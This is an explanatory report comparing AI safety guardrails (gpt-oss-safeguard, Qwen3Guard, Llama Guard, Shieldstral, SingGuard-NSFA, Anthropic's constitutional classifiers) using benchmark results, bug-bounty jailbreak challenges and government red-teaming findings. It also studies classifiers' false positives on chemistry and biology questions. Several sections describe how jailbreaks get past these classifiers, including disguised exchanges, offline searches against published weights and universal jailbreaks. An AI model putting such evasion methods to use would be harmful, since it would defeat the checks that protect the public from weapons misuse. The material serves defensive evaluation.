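OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 score of 82.9% for both models on a moderation test that the company released in 2022. On ToxicChat, a public set of questions that users put to a chatbot, the larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. The larger model is six times the size of the smaller one but scored no higher on either test.

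In a harder internal test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy.

| Model | Right on all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (private) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (private) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the guardrail training | 32.5% |

The scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. The comparison between the models is more informative. Training on policies helped a good deal, and OpenAI's internal tool is better than the one it published.

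OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, so outsiders can study the method but do not have the guardrail that protects ChatGPT. That gap matters for the proposal to publish guardrails instead of model weights. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) described the release less carefully, announcing that everyone could now study a moderation model "currently used" in some of the most consequential products.

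OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The company suggests that this older method may be worth the effort for a complex risk that stays the same from year to year.

#### An outside test

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten published guardrails on 1,445 English prompts, which did not include gpt-oss-safeguard among the models under test. Most of the prompts came from public collections. Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which set a harmful request in a plausible professional context. These are the results for five of the ten:

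| Guardrail | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy on the 145 new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 91.8% | 78.0% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B (IBM) | 88.0% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 95.9% | 32.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B (Meta) | 97.3% | 21.8% | 24.8% |

Llama Guard 3 rarely flags harmless prompts, but it let through nearly four in five of the harmful ones. This is partly because about three quarters of the harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections, and Meta publishes a separate small model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect jailbreaks. A company that installed only Llama Guard would still have been exposed to those jailbreaks.

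Young's main finding is that every guardrail was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, with Qwen3Guard falling from 91.0% to 33.8%. These figures are not directly comparable, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, while the public part included hundreds of harmless prompts, which a permissive model gets right by not flagging them. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's counts imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both parts. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, since the same counts imply that it caught about 90% of those in the public part and only about a third of the new ones.

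Young suspects that some developers trained on the public prompts, but can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them to test styles of attack that seemed likely to work. Some error rates differ between the paper's text and its tables, so small differences between models mean little, but these discrepancies are too small to explain a drop from 90% to a third. An operator who picks a guardrail by its score on a public test may get a much weaker one than expected.

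Comparisons by rival developers are less independent, but they can still be useful for comparing other developers' models. *RealGuard* (2026) and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) each present a new guardrail, and in both, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 score below Qwen3Guard on almost every measure of accuracy. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but does worse on most of the measures in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Llama Guard is still a useful example of how a guardrail works, but no longer a good measure of what published guardrails can do.

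#### False positives and delay

How often a guardrail blocks harmless requests depends on what it checks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard on an AI agent that controls a robot. The guardrail wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the robot's input and 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan. Checking the input slightly reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed, from 61.9% to 59.2%.

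The need for speed also limits the choice of guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) required a verdict within a tenth of a second for agents already in service. Models reached over a network could not consistently meet that limit, so the paper turned to open-weight models run on local machines. One small model took a median of 81 milliseconds and approved only 18% of the targeted attacks, but it also approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests, which makes it useless in practice. Another model approved at least 99% of harmless requests in 95 milliseconds, though it let through more of some kinds of attack than the smaller models did. This is a fairly strong practical argument for publishing guardrails, because a company with such a limit can't use a guardrail that stays on someone else's computers.

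### The guardrails of 2026

Newer guardrails combine the speed of a classifier with some of gpt-oss-safeguard's flexibility. Mistral, a French AI company, released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and the model answers with one word. The application uses the model's raw scores for the two words, z_yes and z_no, to compute

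s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

which is a number between 0 and 1. Mistral's default is to treat anything above 0.5 as a violation, and the operator can move that threshold.

The training shows that developers have to teach a model to follow new policies. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, converted many public datasets into the same question format, then had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. For example, they paired a text about planning arson with a question about violence, for which the answer is yes, and a question about a related harm, for which the answer is no. They then tested versions of the model on policies that differed from those in training. A model with no safety training found no violations. Training on the public data raised its F1 to 61.1%, and adding the rewritten texts raised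 it to 84.4%.

On ordinary text moderation, the finished Shieldstral model had an average F1 of 84.9%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) claims that the model "outperforms models up to 7x its size", but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is within that range, tied with it on the first test and beat it on the second. Shieldstral's result is still impressive because it answers in one word, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first. All these figures come from Mistral.

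SingGuard-NSFA is a guardrail for AI agents from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, the company's SingGuard Team (2026) lists 185 kinds of risk, including hidden instructions, stolen passwords and destructive commands, and deliberately leaves out subjects such as violence and pornography. The guardrail comes in four sizes, from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters. It can write an analysis for a human reviewer, or return only a set of scores in 45 to 57 milliseconds.

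The team reports that all four sizes reach an F1 of at least 94% on the two test sets it built, 6 to 12 points better than the best competitor. There is good reason to discount these scores, because the team made the test data with the same four-stage process as the training data, though with different instructions and a check for near-duplicates. Two of the seven AI models that voted on the correct test labels had also labelled or verified the training data, so the test partly measures agreement with models that helped train the guardrail. On a third set, which the team adapted from five public tests by other researchers, the largest model scored 91.3%. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* incorrectly reported more than 94% on this set too.

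SingGuard-NSFA also examines one message at a time, so it misses attacks spread over a long conversation. It does not address faults in the surrounding software. Its list covers 8 of the 17 threats to agents in a guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

#### Languages other than English

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard only on English and did not promise that it would work in other languages. The evidence for newer models is better but still thin. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on exam questions, which it warns don't directly measure how well the model classifies content. The multilingual tests in *Shieldstral* cover 17 and 28 languages. SingGuard-NSFA's tests cover 133, mostly through machine translation from English, so they show whether the guardrail recognises translated attacks, which might be quite different from those a native speaker would write.

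### ROOST

Most of these guardrails are each maintained by a single company for as long as it suits that company's business. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that aims to give open safety tools a permanent home. It started at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* lists ROOST's founding partners, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, and several philanthropies, among them the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $7 million a year, which is enough to fund a small engineering team but far too little to train large models.

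ROOST's original plan was mostly about online platforms. It promised free tools for detecting, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material, and engineers to help organisations install them. Its best-known release, gpt-oss-safeguard, concerns language models more directly. ROOST worked on it with OpenAI for months, finding out what developers needed, testing the model and writing documentation. On the day of the release, ROOST also opened the ROOST Model Community, where people who run moderation systems can share their results and advice.

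Discord and two smaller companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, tested the model before its release. OpenAI's announcement does not name any company that had put it into regular use. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, praised the model's ability to interpret different policies. But ROOST helped prepare the model and receives money from OpenAI, so his praise is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

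The companies that fund ROOST's tools also decide which of their own guardrails to publish, and ROOST, a non-profit with under $7 million a year, has little power to press them to publish more. Still, the money has paid for documentation and support, without which a small platform may download a guardrail and never get it running.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Krueger objects to publishing guardrails because an attacker can practise on a private copy. Nolan adds that someone with a classifier's weights can more easily construct text that makes it disregard the policy. Such text may look like nonsense to a person.

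OpenAI's tests give some reason to take this seriously. In one, a user's message tried to make the model print a phrase that its instructions forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI regards this as less important for a guardrail because users don't chat with it, but the text a guardrail checks comes from users, some of whom are attackers. The test used a chat setting, so the rate could be higher or lower when the model is used as a classifier.

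Nolan also worries that companies may install a free guardrail and believe they are safe. Young's results support this, because a company that saw only Qwen3Guard's 91% score on public prompts would be much too confident. But publication isn't really the cause, since a private guardrail with a flattering score would mislead its buyers just as much, and outsiders would be less likely to find out.

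Young left out the commercial filters from OpenAI and Anthropic because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Published guardrails presented no such obstacle, and testing them revealed an unexpected fault. Two of the ten models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nvidia's model did so in 13.6% of its responses and an IBM model in 11.1%. Users do not normally see a guardrail's output, so the more likely danger is that the application finds no verdict in it and lets the request through. Operators can now check for this fault.

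Outsiders have also improved a published guardrail. Ant Group's team attached its own small classifiers to Llama Guard 3, which raised its F1 by 17.6 points on the team's main test, according to Help Net Security. The team needed the published weights because its classifiers use the model's internal numbers. The team measured the gain itself, on its own test, but the result is a concrete example of the benefit that Mavroudis predicted.

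Small firms benefit most from published guardrails. Mavroudis told Nolan that a company unable to train its own classifier could use OpenAI's for automatic moderation. Otherwise, it would realistically have to rent a filter, if it could afford the price and tolerate the delay, or go without. Attackers have a better chance of beating a guardrail that has been published, but this matters little to a firm that would otherwise have none.

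#### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who call secrecy a weak defence usually rely on an idea from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Designs leak sooner or later, and replacing one is slow and expensive, whereas an army can change a key in minutes. Modern ciphers follow this principle, including the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects most internet traffic. Its design is public, and experts have tried to break it for more than two decades. Its shortest key has 128 bits, so an attacker who knows everything else still faces about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

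A guardrail fits this principle less well because it has nothing that works as a key. Its weights are the design, and they also contain all its mistakes. Someone with a copy can search for messages it wrongly scores as safe, and each one will work against every operator who uses the same guardrail in the same way.

The operator's additions are the closest thing a published guardrail has to a secret key. With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, an attacker may not know the policy or the threshold. This helps somewhat, but an attacker can aim for a score low enough to pass almost any threshold, and an input that made the model ignore its policy would work whatever the policy was. Further training on private examples probably offers better protection, because it changes which inputs the model misclassifies. Some mistakes may remain, since attacks on one model sometimes work on another.

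Repairing a guardrail also differs from repairing a cipher. When researchers find a flaw in a cipher, its users can switch to one without the flaw. A developer can retrain a guardrail on a successful attack, but other errors will remain because the guardrail is a statistical model with some error rate on every kind of text. Publication leads people to find and fix faults, as defenders of openness expect, but it does not remove them all.

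Keeping the guardrail private forces every attempt to go through the operator, an advantage that Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't cover. As an invented example, suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets past a guardrail. An attacker with their own copy can test 100,000 rewordings overnight and expect to find about ten that work. An attacker without a copy has to send each one to the operator, and if the operator closes an account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker will need about 100 accounts to find one that works. The advantage disappears if the operator doesn't monitor its accounts, and it shrinks if an attacker can practise on a similar published model.

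Whether a guardrail is worth publishing depends on what it protects against. When the risk is abuse, harassment or rude chatbots, one successful attack does limited harm, and publication gives thousands of small operators a filter they could not have built. A single successful attack on a guardrail against biological weapons might be catastrophic, and only a few developers run models capable enough to need the strongest one. Those developers have better reason to keep the exact classifier private and publish the method, the policy and the results of outside tests. OpenAI has done roughly this by publishing a general tool and keeping Safety Reasoner private. Anthropic has also roughly followed this approach with its constitutional classifiers, whose design it has described publicly.

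## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic keeps its main guardrail against weapons misuse private, but its researchers have published two papers on how they built and tested it. The guardrail consists of classifiers that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls them constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a constitution, a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. No other private guardrail is publicly documented in as much detail, so the papers are a good place to look for evidence that layered guardrails can resist misuse.

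### From written rules to a classifier

Developers have few real conversations about making nerve agents on which to train a classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, solved this by having language models write the examples. They worked in four steps:

1. The team wrote the constitution in two parts. For chemical weapons, the harmful part covers obtaining, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless part covers subjects such as school chemistry, common medicines and cooking.
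2. A language model without refusal training wrote questions on the subjects in both parts, and then answers to them. An ordinary model would have refused to write the harmful ones.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The wording changed but the label stayed the same.
4. The team fine-tuned language models on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.

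Including the harmless part of the constitution made the classifiers more than 40% better at stopping jailbreaks, probably because they learned where the boundary lies and the team could then set a stricter threshold without blocking too many ordinary questions. The harmless part even includes other crimes, such as counterfeiting money, so that the chemical weapons classifier leaves those to other safeguards.

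Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these classifiers learn their rules during training, so a change to the rules means generating new examples and training again.

The 2025 version has an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token of Claude's answer, the output classifier estimates

p(the complete answer is harmful | the tokens so far)

and the system cuts the answer off if this probability passes a threshold. The user will already have seen the beginning of the answer, so the team checked how much leaked out. In 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful.

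### Testing the 2025 version

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to find security faults. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten weapons questions. A language model graded the answers against a checklist of key facts, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

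None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product.

The team ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, probably a low figure because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily. Built-in refusals reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers, which suggests that the layers do not all miss the same attacks.

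Sharma and colleagues next built a version affordable for a company to use, with smaller classifiers and a longer harmless list. Of the computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against Claude's built-in safeguards alone and 4.4% with the classifiers on. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this increase was not statistically significant.

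Chemists would have noticed the classifiers more than other users would. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam and 26% of those in a much harder one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones weren't capable enough at chemistry.

#### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack an online version that guarded against chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

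The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them. Even so, volunteers working for a modest prize needed only a few thousand hours to find a universal jailbreak.

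### Why Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions and could not recognise a wrong one. They illustrate this with a process in which every step has to succeed. A novice with an unrestricted model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers on, the team assumes that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time, based on its best tester, and otherwise gets a half-detailed answer that works half the time. The chance of completing a step is then

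0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the unrestricted novice succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰) and the restricted one about twice in a million attempts (0.77⁵⁰). That is nearly a 40,000-fold reduction, and the team's simulation gives a median reduction of 100,000-fold.

The team presents this as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, the chance of completing a step rises to about 0.947 with the classifiers on and 0.9975 without them. The reduction over 50 steps then shrinks from five orders of magnitude to about 13-fold, which is still worth having.

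The programmer Simon Willison (2025) disagreed with the focus on universal jailbreaks, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The public challenge gave his objection some support. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the four winners passed all eight levels with several different jailbreaks, without a universal one.

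### The 2026 version

Attackers later found ways to make a request and its answer each look harmless when read alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their own copy of the 2025 design. Participants found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These attacks took an average of 27 hours to find.

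The model works less well when such attacks make it answer in a disguised form. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

#### Judging the request and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each reply together with the request. A reply such as "add the second one slowly" is impossible to judge without the request, so a classifier that receives only the reply will often let it through.

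The exchange classifier cut the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks by more than half. But it took 50% more compute to run than the 2025 design, because a larger model had to check every answer.

#### Sending only doubtful cases to the larger classifier

To save money, the team put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, in front of it. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the main classifier, which alone decides whether to block. If the smaller classifier flags a harmless question, the extra check uses some computing time but the user still gets an answer, so the team could set it to pass on anything remotely suspicious.

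This two-stage arrangement used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier alone. Part of the saving came from the team's switch to a newer main classifier, which by itself cut the computing power the system needed by a factor of three.

#### Linear probes

The last change was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal numbers, or activations. The probe joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one long list, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, and adds up the results:

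z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's and b are the probe's learned parameters, and a higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model about the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

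A simple probe is prone to false alarms because one odd token can produce a high score. During training, the team averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens so that only a sustained run of high scores counts as harmful. Once deployed, the system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

The team also had to deal with the fact that each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a perfectly innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe that the innocent paragraph is harmful too. The team avoided this by giving each position t in the text a weight in training of

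weight(t) = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. If the opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage counts about 400 times as much (e⁶), so the probe can go on scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts the most weight on whichever passage scored highest, which teaches the probe not to make that mistake again.

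On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and nearly as well as the main one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

In the finished system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. The system then combines their scores:

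z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25, and the system allows the exchange if that score is below its threshold. This combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that layers can fail somewhat independently when they use different information.

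*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month. In that design, probes check all traffic, and a classifier that needs more compute handles only what they flag.

### How well the 2026 version holds

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each design and used the same kind of scoring. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

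| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Finished system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 40-fold reduction the team claims is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The 2025 design uses almost 30 times as much compute as the finished system.

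The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from those 19 or so conversations in 2025, but the team's own copy of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the finished system does. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month ending on 1 January 2026.

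The security result comes from 1,736 hours of red teaming, in which testers found one high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours of work. One discovery is too few to show how much better the finished system is than the 2025 design. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed some of the questions and the prizes between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

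The team reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the finished system, meaning that no single attack got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. An attack that worked on six or seven questions would not count, nor would several attacks that together worked on all eight, as happened in the public challenge. All the questions were about weapons, so the result doesn't show how well the system resists misuse for hacking or fraud.

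The result also depends on who tested the system. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Such experts could well find some in the finished system too.

Anthropic wrote the questions, set the scoring, recruited the testers and reported the results, and it sells the product that the classifiers protect. It deserves credit for publishing the footnote, but a buyer or regulator would still want the same test run by someone with no financial stake in the result.

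### When harmful requests are rare

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most of the classifiers' flags can be false alarms, as in the F1 example above. This is because harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic.

Suppose an operator receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
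|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |

The share of flags that are correct is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

so about 98% of the people whose requests the classifier flags have done nothing wrong. A better detection rate would barely change this. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, 2.0% of its flags would be correct. Only a lower false positive rate would help much.

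#### Blocking

This is tolerable if the operator only blocks the request. One harmless request in 2,000 fails, and most of those users can ask something else. Banning every flagged account would be indefensible, because it would punish about 53 innocent users for each guilty one.

False alarms are also spread unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. Most users will never have one, but a virologist might have several a day. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, the model's classifier flagged almost every biology question. Anthropic chose this deliberately, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

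Anthropic softened the effect by sending flagged questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, instead of refusing them. In August 2026 it also rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology questions by about 85%. Rewriting the constitution is therefore a practical way to change what a guardrail blocks, though it took several weeks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes the company as saying that false positives will "inevitably remain". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes safeguards against hacking that the company added when it brought Fable 5 back in July after a suspension.

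#### Human review

People could check the flags before the operator takes any further action. Finding 95 harmful requests among 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours at five minutes per flag, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A large company can afford that, but a small one probably can't.

The operator could save time by reviewing only accounts with several flags, but this would pick out scientists along with attackers because false alarms are not spread evenly across users. At the 26% error rate that Sharma and colleagues found on hard chemistry questions, a chemist would have three flags after about a dozen questions. If false alarms were spread evenly, a harmless user who sent 100 requests would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more.

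Even after a full investigation, reviewers may not be able to tell whether a user means harm, because the text of a conversation often shows little about why someone asked for something. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned their accounts, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company could not say the scientists had intended any harm.

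### Conversations the classifiers never checked

An accurate classifier can still fail to block a harmful answer if the software around it doesn't respond correctly to its flags. During the test of the 2025 prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

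*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger gap, which lasted eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its human feedback platforms without the biological weapons classifiers. Outside contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed the gap because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the companies supplying the contractors.

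When Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. The search found very little possible real misuse, although the model may have missed some. It is also a real example of the base-rate problem, because about 95% of the flagged conversations came from staff or red teamers.

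The episode complicates the case for closed weights, because a developer that can check every request may still fail to do so. Anthropic was at least able to fix the fault after finding it and review the conversations.

### What other developers can reuse

Anthropic has published the training method, the probe's equations, the ratio for mixing the two scores, and a sample constitution for chemical weapons. It has not released the trained classifiers or their training data, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect the system.

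This is enough for a competent team to build something similar. The team would need a language model that doesn't refuse to write harmful examples, and if it didn't have its own, it could use an open-weight model with the refusals removed. These altered models, which worry critics of open weights, are therefore also useful for making guardrails.

If Anthropic published its classifiers, other developers could use only part of the system. The main classifier works on text, so it could check any model's answers. The probe, like other guardrails that work on internal activity, fits only one model. A probe for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each has 188,416 coefficients, one for each activation, so it wouldn't fit a model with a different number of activations. Two models of the same shape would still need different probes if they were trained separately, since the thousandth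 activation might respond to chemistry in one and to French grammar in the other. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes an even narrower probe, which works only on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B.

Although a trained probe is hard to share, the method is easy to share because anyone with the model's weights can train a new probe with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training data, and using more did not help. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

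This result is a problem for the proposal to publish guardrails and withhold weights. The probe supplies just over half of the final score and most of the compute savings, so other developers would get the main classifier without the lightweight first stage that makes it practical to run on everything.

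## Outside tests of layered safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute has published more about AI safeguards than any other tester with no financial stake in the result. The institute is a government body that has evaluated more than 30 AI systems since November 2023. To test safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break a company's own rules. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does related work.

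Both bodies rely on companies for access. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave both bodies several versions of its constitutional classifiers, running on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before it released those models. Both bodies found weaknesses before and after release. In May 2025 the UK institute also began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI made this testing ongoing rather than limiting it to one launch.

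This kind of access works well for finding and fixing faults but less well for informing customers, because the company learns the details and the public gets a summary.

CAISI seems to have published less than the UK institute about how long safeguards against weapons misuse hold. Its work with OpenAI has concentrated on agent security, and CyberScoop reports that they found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest to develop new attacks, run with the security company Gray Swan. Contests like this test whether outsiders can turn an agent against its user, which is a different problem from a user seeking help with a weapon.

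### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute published its main results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

To show the progress developers have made, the institute compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert tried to get each one to help with biological misuse. The earlier system's safeguards held for 10 minutes, because it still had a publicly known weakness. The later system's held for more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

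Luck probably doesn't explain this difference, although one search per system is weak evidence because search times depend heavily on chance. If the two systems were equally strong and testers found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the later search would take at least 40 times as long as the earlier one only about 2% of the time.

The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers. Developers had trained models to reason about safety rules before answering, added live monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and put more effort into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show which of these helped most.

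The improvement is real, but it is an improvement from ten minutes to one working day.

### Differences between developers, fields and kinds of access

Seven hours is also close to the best case. The AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and it attributes the difference mostly to how much effort each company puts into defence. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a hard science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

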